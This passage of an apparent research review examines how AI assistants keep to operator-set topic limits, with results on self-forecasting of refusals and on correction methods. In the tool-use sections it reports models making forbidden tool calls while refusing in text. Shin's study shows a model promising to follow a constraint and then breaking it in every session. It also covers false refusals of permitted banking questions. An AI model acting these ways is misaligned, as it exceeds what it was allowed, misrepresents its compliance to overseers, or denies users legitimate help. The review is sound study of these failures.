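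The results on harmless requests are hard to reconcile with the method. According to the paper, a model with an absolute rule should refuse even the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, and answering one counts as a violation. DeepSeek-V3.1 had absolute rules in 34 categories but refused only 38% of XSTest prompts, so one would expect many violations there. Yet all 14,072 reported violations come from SORRY-Bench. Mittal takes this as confirmation that the inconsistencies are real, but the audit may not have scored the safe prompts against those rules.

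In some categories the stated rule looks like the mistake. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would always refuse requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Most people would consider the post harmless. A question about a model's "safety policy" on a named topic invites it to state a prohibition, and Mittal acknowledges that the five questions may push models towards absolute commitments. (Models can also be wrong about why they abstained, as the logic problems with an "Unknown" option showed.)

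*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that models' stated preferences between two values matched their choices in concrete scenarios much better when the models could say they were neutral than when they had to pick one. Forcing an answer can therefore cause part of the mismatch between what models say and what they do.

### Forecasting the response to one request

A bank could instead ask the model about one request at a time. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Tanay Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse a given request, then sent them the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings.

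The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with d′ and c. A positive c here means a bias against forecasting a refusal. The last two columns cover requests that a model answered in some wordings and refused in others.

| Model | Correct | d′ | c | Correct where it usually answered | Correct where it usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
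| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 3.29 | −0.86 | 55.6 | 66.7 |

High accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answers change under an edited prompt only 5% of the time, so that it could score 95% by always predicting no change. The printed error counts, d′ and c imply that Sonnet 4 refused about a quarter of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Always predicting that the model would answer would have been right about 74% of the time for Sonnet 4 and 60% for GPT-5.2. Both models predicted their own behavior much more accurately than that.

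That advantage shrinks or disappears where a model's behaviour varied across the three wordings. A model that always predicted its more common response would be right in two thirds of these cases. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and the Claude models did somewhat better.

Gondil measures the drop with d′, which fell for GPT-5.2 from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. The 1.78 means little, because there are no refusals to forecast when a model answers every wording. The standard correction for zero counts then sets the hit rate at 50%, so d′ depends only on how often the model wrongly forecast a refusal. The fall in accuracy, from 96.4% to 66.0%, is better evidence that GPT-5.2 was worse at forecasting its responses to requests it usually answered.

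The models' forecasts were wrong in both directions. Sonnet 4 answered 60 times after forecasting a refusal and refused only 3 times after forecasting an answer. GPT-5.2 answered unexpectedly 45 times and refused unexpectedly 55 times. Mittal's audit could hardly have found unexpected refusals, because its rules predicted a refusal for every harmful request.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. The main results include partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

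An older test gave much worse results. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict whether they would answer each of about 1,000 questions, some of them prohibited. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by answering questions they had predicted they would not answer. But some of these errors may not be failures of self-prediction, because each model also judged whether its own response contained an answer, and replies in the wrong format counted as errors.

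A model can describe its refusal rule inaccurately and still forecast its individual responses well. Stating a rule about copyright infringement requires it to generalise over requests it hasn't seen, whereas it can see the exact wording of a request when forecasting its response. For example, a model that claims to refuse all religious persuasion might correctly forecast that it will write the post about Hinduism. The audit and the forecasting study also used different models, which could explain part of the difference in their results. An operator would still do better to ask a model about particular requests than about its general policy, and better still to send the requests and check the responses.

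Models can badly mispredict their own behaviour even when they are shown the exact prompt. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, an edit added a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer, but it changed GPT-5.5's in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. Across 18 models and several kinds of mostly harmless task, the researchers found that models had a limited ability to predict their own behaviour.

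### Recognising a harm and helping anyway

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) compared whether models recognise a harm with whether they help cause it. It used 140 scenarios, each with two prompts. One prompt asked the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and the other asked for help causing it. Five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters received each prompt three times.

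A judge model scored the responses from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a gap when a model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm and at least 3 for giving harmful guidance. The table gives percentages for each domain.

| Domain | Gave guidance (score 3 or more) | Gave guidance (score 4 or more) | Identified the harm yet gave guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | 14.7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Corruption | 21.7 | 3.3 | 13 |
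| Environmental crime | 24.7 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Elections | 25.0 | 9.3 | 14 |
| Labour | 49.7 | 5.7 | 39 |
| Science fraud | 69.7 | 21.7 | 53 |
| Surveillance | 85.7 | 56.7 | 79 |

The last column mostly follows the first. The recognition prompt told models that there was a harm to identify, which made a high score easier to get. So the gap largely measures how often models helped, and it doesn't show that they recognised the harm while helping. No one asked the models whether they would refuse, either. A model that explains how workplace monitoring threatens privacy and then designs a monitoring system is less inconsistent than one that promises not to design the system and then does.

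The rates also depend heavily on the minimum guidance score used. Raising it from 3 to 4 cuts the rate for science fraud from 69.7% to 21.7%. Gemma 3 27B, which was also one of the five models tested, judged the responses. A second model agreed closely with it on a sample of 140 responses, but no person checked the scores.

Commercial models helped much less often. Bugaud ran the same scenarios on five of them through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own instructions and filters. The average rate of guidance was 12.6% for GPT-4.1, 9.0% for GPT-5.2 and between 0.2% and 1.2% for three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 discussed the harms but almost never helped with them. Bugaud sees the same gap there, but recognising a harm and then declining to assist is consistent behaviour.

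### Refusing in text and acting through tools

When a model can use software tools, its text and its actions can conflict in the same task. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Users asked for data that the models were not supposed to retrieve. A program checked for forbidden tool calls and for refusal language in the model's final message.

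Even when the system prompt told models to verify that an action was authorised, the researchers found 219 cases, about 5% of the runs under that prompt, in which a model made a forbidden call and then refused in text. When the system prompt instead told models to call the relevant tools before responding, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share was 7.2%.

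The 79.3% is less striking than it looks because the final message came after the tool calls. A model could have followed the prompt's instruction to use the tools first, retrieved the records, seen that they were confidential and declined to pass them on. By definition, none of these cases revealed the planted personal data in the final text.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility but argue that the forbidden call is itself the violation. That is reasonable if the operator has forbidden access to the data as well as disclosure. They also argue that exploration doesn't easily explain the 167 of 219 cases in which the model made only one forbidden call. But a model that looked once and then declined would also have made only one call.

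A larger test, *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, October 2026), found the same conflict in a smaller share of cases. It gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as filtering job applicants by sex, in five languages. The models made a substantive tool call in 16,822 of 194,368 completed trials. In 8.57% of those, or about 0.7% of all completed trials, a judge model found a harmful call together with a refusal or ethical objection.

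When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated organisation, 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed its files, records or settings. Models varied greatly in how often they objected while making a harmful call. Llama-4-Scout did so in 137 of the 272 trials in which it made a substantive call, whereas GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made none.

The overall rate is uncertain because the judge often failed to distinguish objections from plain compliance. In a check of 83 Portuguese cases, a human annotator confirmed only two thirds of those the judge had put in this category, and the judge had missed others. Correcting for both errors gives an estimate of 12.9% (interval 4.9% to 24.1%). The category also includes objections that stop short of refusal, so the share of explicit refusals is lower. Still, an operator who checked only the text for refusals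 would miss some harmful actions.

### Harmless requests outside the limit

The bank could test this by asking the assistant whether it will write Python for a customer and then asking it for the function. No published study seems to have run such a test with harmless out-of-scope requests.

The role-play experiments come closest to comparing what models say they will refuse with what they refuse. Han and colleagues found that models often answered questions about things they had said the character wouldn't know. They also checked whether the models knew the facts they were supposed to withhold. GPT-5.5 gave the true answer in 519 cases where it had said the character wouldn't know it. In 510 of those cases, it also answered a factual question correctly when it played the person the question was about. But the models had described what a character knows, not what they themselves would decline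 to answer.

Zhang found that hidden information could affect a character's actions as well as its words. Four open models chose which of two places the character would search. The prompt included a fact about the right place that the character couldn't have perceived. Changing this fact to favour a given place made the models 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose it. The search was harmless, so at least in these models, a failure to apply a known limit doesn't depend on a harmful request.

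A model has also broken an explicit promise about a harmless task. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time, without scripts or delegation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, agreed in all ten sessions but took a shortcut every time. Shin argues that such gaps are inevitable when training rewards what a model writes without observing what it does. Yet removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time. Because the promise was about how to do a task rather than whether to decline one, the bank can't infer from it how often its assistant would break a promise not to write code.

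## How far training and prompting can correct the failure, and at what cost

If answering is only a default that training left in place, a better prompt or more training should make the bank's assistant decline the Python request and still explain how to activate a card. A method that makes the assistant decline both requests more often only replaces one error with another, so any correction has to be judged on both how often the assistant declines out-of-scope requests and how often it accepts in-scope ones.

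### Reminders after the question

The easiest correction is a sentence that the operator's software adds after each user message. Lei and colleagues tried two versions on the assistants in *OffTopicEval*. One tells the model to "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". The other asks the model to restate the question in its shortest form and then respond, which should remove any wording that disguises the question.

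The table shows how the system-prompt reminder affected the English results, in percent. The last column gives d′ (sensitivity) for disguised questions.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Disguised refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 → 98.29 | 4.21 → 85.43 | 0.9 → 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.57 → 86.19 | 23.95 → 96.80 | 0.3 → 2.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 73.14 → 79.65 | 76.44 → 99.27 | 1.3 → 3.3 |
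| Phi-4 15B | 95.14 → 84.38 | 27.75 → 80.03 | 1.1 → 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 → 98.19 | 63.35 → 73.36 | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 → 56.57 | 37.32 → 93.81 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.71 → 37.14 | 18.21 → 69.30 | −0.3 → 0.2 |

The reminder raised Llama-3.3's combined score from 53.92 to 94.99. It contains no information about banking, so the model must already have been able to tell most disguised questions from real ones. This suggests that the model was failing to apply the limit rather than failing to recognise it. The order to forget the text above may also have removed the disguises' pressure not to decline.

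The same sentence lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's combined score from 79.90 to 71.44, and the model declined 43% of in-scope questions. Its d′ hardly changed, so it had mostly become more likely to decline any question. It may have interpreted "the above text" as including the customer's question, though Lei and colleagues did not test this.

Restating the question was gentler on Gemini, which then accepted 82% of in-scope questions and refused 71% of disguised ones. It helped Llama-3.3 much less, raising refusals of disguised questions only to 37%. GPT-5 did about equally well with either reminder, scoring 92.17 after restating the question and 91.89 after the system-prompt reminder. (The paper's prose swaps these two results, but its table has them the right way round.)

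A reminder that works in one language can fail in another. The system-prompt reminder slightly raised the share of in-scope questions that Mistral Small accepted in English, but cut it from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. Llama-3.3 still accepted more than 91% in both Chinese and Hindi.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested changes to the system prompt itself on 13 models, using safe and unsafe requests. They wrote prompts with eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity. The vaguest only named the priority, and the clearest added a rule for uncertain cases. From the vaguest to the clearest, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, meaning that models refused more readily. Average d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, which was not statistically significant. A model with those averages would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and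 5.8% of safe requests instead of 4.6%.

This finding may not fully apply to limits like the bank's. A model can learn in training which requests are harmful, but it can learn the bank's limit only from the prompt, so the prompt matters more in the bank's case. The evidence on the newest models is also thin, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests.

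### Training on conversations that go off topic

Developers can also train the model to decline. In *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced training on off-topic turns. They had a language model write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, travel and banking, each under detailed instructions about its subject. For each conversation, the model also wrote five distractors, user messages that lead away from the subject. In the training examples, the assistant answers each distractor with a fixed apology.

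The researchers kept the banking conversations out of training and used them for testing. NVIDIA's own 43B model declined 23% of the banking distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo before this training and 99% after it. Two experts then wrote harder distractors for 20 of the conversations. The model declined 10% of these before training and 75% after, and it still engaged with more than 99% of on-topic messages. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 16% to 81%, and it engaged with almost as many on-topic messages as before.

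The harder distractors stayed closer to the conversation. In an example from Sreedhar and colleagues, a user has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a book recommendation would change the subject abruptly, while a question about beaches near Miami would follow naturally, even though it is also outside the job of booking flights.

The scoring may have favoured the trained models, because it checked for phrases from the apology they had been trained to give. A model that steered the user back in its own words could have counted as a failure. The training did not seem to reduce general helpfulness. When the researchers added the conversations to a 15B model's training mix, its score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of ten, rose from 7.26 to 7.42.

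### Comparing ways to limit a model

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several methods on small open models from 2023 and 2024. In one experiment they limited Mistral 7B to six language tasks, such as summarising and judging sentiment, and trained it to decline mathematics and program execution. In another they reversed the two groups. They then tested the model on kinds of request that appeared in neither group, such as general knowledge questions and recipes.

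The methods included supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and a probe, which decided from the model's hidden states whether to let it answer. The last was Circuit Breakers, a method from research on harmful requests that damages the model's ability to answer. Its training minimises two quantities:

for requests to accept: ‖h_new − h_old‖²

for requests to decline: max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

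where h_old is the hidden state before training and h_new the state after it. The first term keeps the model as it was on permitted tasks. The second falls to zero when the new state is at right angles to the old one, and by then the model can no longer write a coherent answer.

With every training method, the model declined at least 95% of off-topic requests of the kinds used in training. The table gives percentages for the harder part of the test. Every method also used a system prompt stating the limit on topics.

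| Method | Language tasks: in-scope declined | Language tasks: new kinds declined | Mathematics and programs: in-scope declined | Mathematics and programs: new kinds declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| Direct preference optimization | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |
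| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated false refusals, but in the first experiment it left the model worse at declining new kinds of request than it was with the prompt alone. That training included only two kinds of off-topic task. In the second experiment, the training included six, and the model declined 52% of new kinds of request. The permitted tasks also differed between the experiments, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on more kinds of off-topic task.

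Yunis and colleagues tested the effect of variety by spreading the same number of off-topic examples over more kinds of task. Supervised fine-tuning improved considerably, while Circuit Breakers had its advantage when the examples were all alike. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so a bank would do better to collect many kinds of off-topic request than many requests of one kind. The researchers recommend fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get, partly because small changes in training length could ruin Circuit Breakers.

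The acceptance rate does not measure the quality of the answers. Models trained with direct preference optimization declined only 1% of the permitted language tasks, but their answers averaged 0.21 for quality, compared with 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.25 with the prompt alone. A bank that used direct preference optimization would often give its customers poor answers.

Circuit Breakers can make a model decline by producing gibberish. In a longer version of the paper, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) give examples of a model limited to sentiment analysis and asked for a letter to the user's younger self. With only the system prompt, the model wrote the letter. After Circuit Breakers, it repeated "words" and "TV" over and over, which the researchers counted as declining. The user gets no letter, so this is an abstention, but the bank would have to detect the gibberish and send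 its fixed sentence instead.

The researchers counted the probe as declining when it blocked a request. For the prompt, fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, they searched the first 30 characters of the response for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", so a response that apologized and then gave the Python function would count as declining. They also tried several attacks, including one that put a permitted exchange before the off-topic request. Circuit Breakers and the probe resisted the attacks better than fine-tuning did, but no method came close to stopping them all.

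### Whether learned abstention has the right boundaries

A model that has learned to decline programming should also decline to sort dates in Python, but it should still help a customer use the bank's app. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) tested whether models keep to boundaries like these, using 394 harmless concepts from a database that records which concepts fall under which. If the banned concept is rivers, the model should also decline questions about the Nile, a narrower concept. It should answer questions about oceans, a neighbouring concept, and about bodies of water in general, a broader one.

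These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Method | Banned concept declined | Narrower concepts declined | Neighbouring and broader concepts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 97.4 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 97.0 | 83.8 | 68.6 |
| Activation steering | 97.6 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2 | 76.3 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization | 70.2 | 67.4 | 75.5 |

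No method reliably declined questions about narrower concepts while still answering questions about related ones. When told to avoid a concept, Llama still answered more than a quarter of the questions about narrower concepts within it and refused more than a fifth of the related questions it should have answered. Given a plain instruction, GPT-4o answered 95.3% of the questions about related concepts but declined only 69.2% of those about narrower ones.

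Across the models tested, fine-tuning carried over best from the banned concept to narrower ones. With fine-tuning, abstention was 7 points lower on the narrower concepts than on the banned concept, compared with 21 to 26 points lower with prompting and steering. But the training set included questions about narrower concepts, whereas the plain instruction came with no examples. Missing knowledge, such as not knowing that something is a river, could explain at most 35% of the failures.

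Models fine-tuned to decline questions on a combined topic, such as drinking alcohol in parks, answered only 47.7% of the related questions they should have answered. Vasisht and colleagues found that, on these topics, models best balanced declining and answering under activation steering.

Some of the apparent false refusals are debatable, because a good answer to a broad question about bodies of water might have to mention rivers. The bank's limit also differs from these bans because it permits one subject and excludes everything else. A boundary drawn slightly too wide around banking would therefore let in questions about tax or investments, but not about Python.

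### Rewarding abstention

Reinforced Hesitation, described earlier, made models more cautious by penalising wrong answers. *Abstain-R1* instead penalises abstaining on answerable questions. It first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on examples of abstaining, then trained it with rewards on a mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" scores 0.3, and a correct explanation of what is missing adds 0.7.

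The penalty determines how sure the model should be before it abstains. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, p the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, and k the penalty for abstaining wrongly. If the model can explain what is missing, abstaining earns u − k(1 − u) on average and answering earns p(1 − u). Abstaining is better when

u > (p + k) / (1 + p + k).

At p = 0.5, the model should abstain when u exceeds 1/3 if there is no penalty, but only when u exceeds 3/5 if the penalty is 1. Removing the penalty should therefore increase both kinds of abstention, and it did. The table gives percentages.

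| Model | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: abstained | Answerable: correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 | −0.4 |
| Trained, no penalty | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 | 1.3 |
| Trained, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9 | 22.8 | 57.1 | 1.1 |
| Trained, penalty of 1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 | 1.3 |

The model trained without the penalty abstained more readily than the one trained with the full penalty, but it was no better at separating the two kinds of question. Overall, training improved the separation, although part of that gain may come from learning the required format, since a response counted as an abstention only if it put "I don't know" in a marked box.

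Prompting also produced much of the gain. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones, for a d′ of about 1.0. Including unanswerable questions in the training also reduced the number of correct answers to answerable ones. A version trained without them answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, ten percentage points more than the full version, but abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones.

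### Steering the hidden states

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden state as it writes, without changing its weights. *EnSToM* (Suh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) built such a vector for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, by comparing refusals of NVIDIA's distractors with replies that engaged with them. Adding the vector to every response raised the refusal rate for distractors from 28% to 80%, but lowered the rate of engagement with on-topic messages from 94% to 70%.

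They then varied the strength of the push. At the model's 16th layer, distractors tended to give lower entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The vector's strength was

C = 1.5 / (1 + e^(5(H − 7.5)))

where H is the entropy. At H = 7 the strength is about 1.4, and at H = 8 about 0.1, so the vector mostly leaves on-topic messages alone. With the best setting, the model declined 71% of distractors and engaged with 90% of on-topic messages. Suh and colleagues chose the threshold by trial, and another model or product would probably need a different one.

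Lei and colleagues also tried steering, using the difference between a model's hidden states under the normal system prompt and under an inverted one that told the model to decline in-scope questions. For the bank's assistant, Qwen-3 4B's refusals of disguised questions rose from 24% to 45%, and its acceptance of banking questions fell from 97% to 91%. Ministral 8B still refused only 6% of disguised questions. These results come from the best layer and steering strength for each case, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

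### A classifier in front of the model

An operator can also use a separate classifier, instead of the chatbot, to decide which messages to decline. The classifier receives the system prompt and the user's message, estimates the probability that the message is off topic, and blocks it if that probability is above some threshold. The bank's software then sends the fixed sentence, so the chatbot cannot add the function.

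*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes two such classifiers built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which has used the method internally since September 2024. The team had no real user messages before launch, so it used GPT-4o to write system prompts with matching on-topic and off-topic messages. On 17,201 held-out examples, the better classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off topic. GPT-4o, when instructed to refuse off-topic questions, caught 97%, and 94% of the messages it flagged were off topic. With equal numbers of both kinds of message, those figures mean that the classifier wrongly blocked about 1% of on-topic messages and GPT-4o about 6%.

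Real traffic is rarely so balanced. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages a day and 500 are off topic. At the same error rates, the classifier would block 495 of those and also 95 of the 9,500 banking questions. About one in six blocked messages would be a banking question. Raising the threshold would block fewer banking questions but let more off-topic messages through.

The 99% figures probably also depend on how closely the test resembled the training data. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three other collections with random system prompts, which made nearly all of them off topic. The classifier that had done best on the synthetic messages caught only 74% to 83% of these requests, while the other caught 86% to 99%.

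Neither classifier uses earlier turns, so a follow-up such as "and in euros?" could look off topic. A topic check would also let through the question about a transfer to Brazil, which is about banking but has no answer in the fee schedule.

### The methods side by side

The table shows the change each method made, in percent, with d′ calculated from the two rates. The tests differ in difficulty, so only changes within a row are comparable. The last row compares the separate classifier with GPT-4o given an instruction.

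| Method | Model and test | Should decline: declined | Should answer: accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt reminder | Llama-3.3 70B, disguised questions | 4 → 85 | 99.6 → 98 | 0.9 → 3.2 |
| System-prompt reminder | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, disguised questions | 37 → 94 | 97 → 57 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Training on off-topic turns | NVIDIA 43B, expert-written distractors | 10 → 75 | 99 → 99.5 | 1.1 → 3.2 |
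| Fine-tuning on two off-topic tasks | Mistral 7B, new kinds of request | 42 → 28 | 90 → 99 | 1.1 → 1.7 |
| Circuit Breakers | Mistral 7B, new kinds of request | 42 → 79 | 90 → 90 | 1.1 → 2.1 |
| Reward with a penalty of 1 | Qwen2.5-3B, unanswerable questions | 9 → 68 | 81 → 80 | −0.4 → 1.3 |
| Steering scaled by entropy | Llama-2-7B, distractors | 28 → 71 | 94 → 90 | 1.0 → 1.8 |
| Separate classifier | Synthetic messages | 97 → 99 | 94 → 99 | 3.4 → 4.7 |

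The best evidence that the default to answer is a correctable gap comes from training on off-topic turns, which taught a model to decline even in a field absent from its training, with no visible loss of on-topic replies. But fine-tuning can also make the failure worse. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B was better at telling permitted tasks from new kinds of request, as its higher d′ shows, but it was also much more inclined to answer, so an operator would have seen more off-topic answers than before.

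None of these experiments trained a current flagship model. *OffTopicEval* used disguised questions to test only the reminders and steering, so it is unknown whether training on varied off-topic turns would also withstand them.

A bank could combine a classifier with a trained chatbot, so that an off-topic request has to get past both, but the false refusals would also add up. If the classifier blocked 1% of banking questions and the chatbot declined 2% of the rest, nearly 3% of customers with banking questions would get the fixed refusal.
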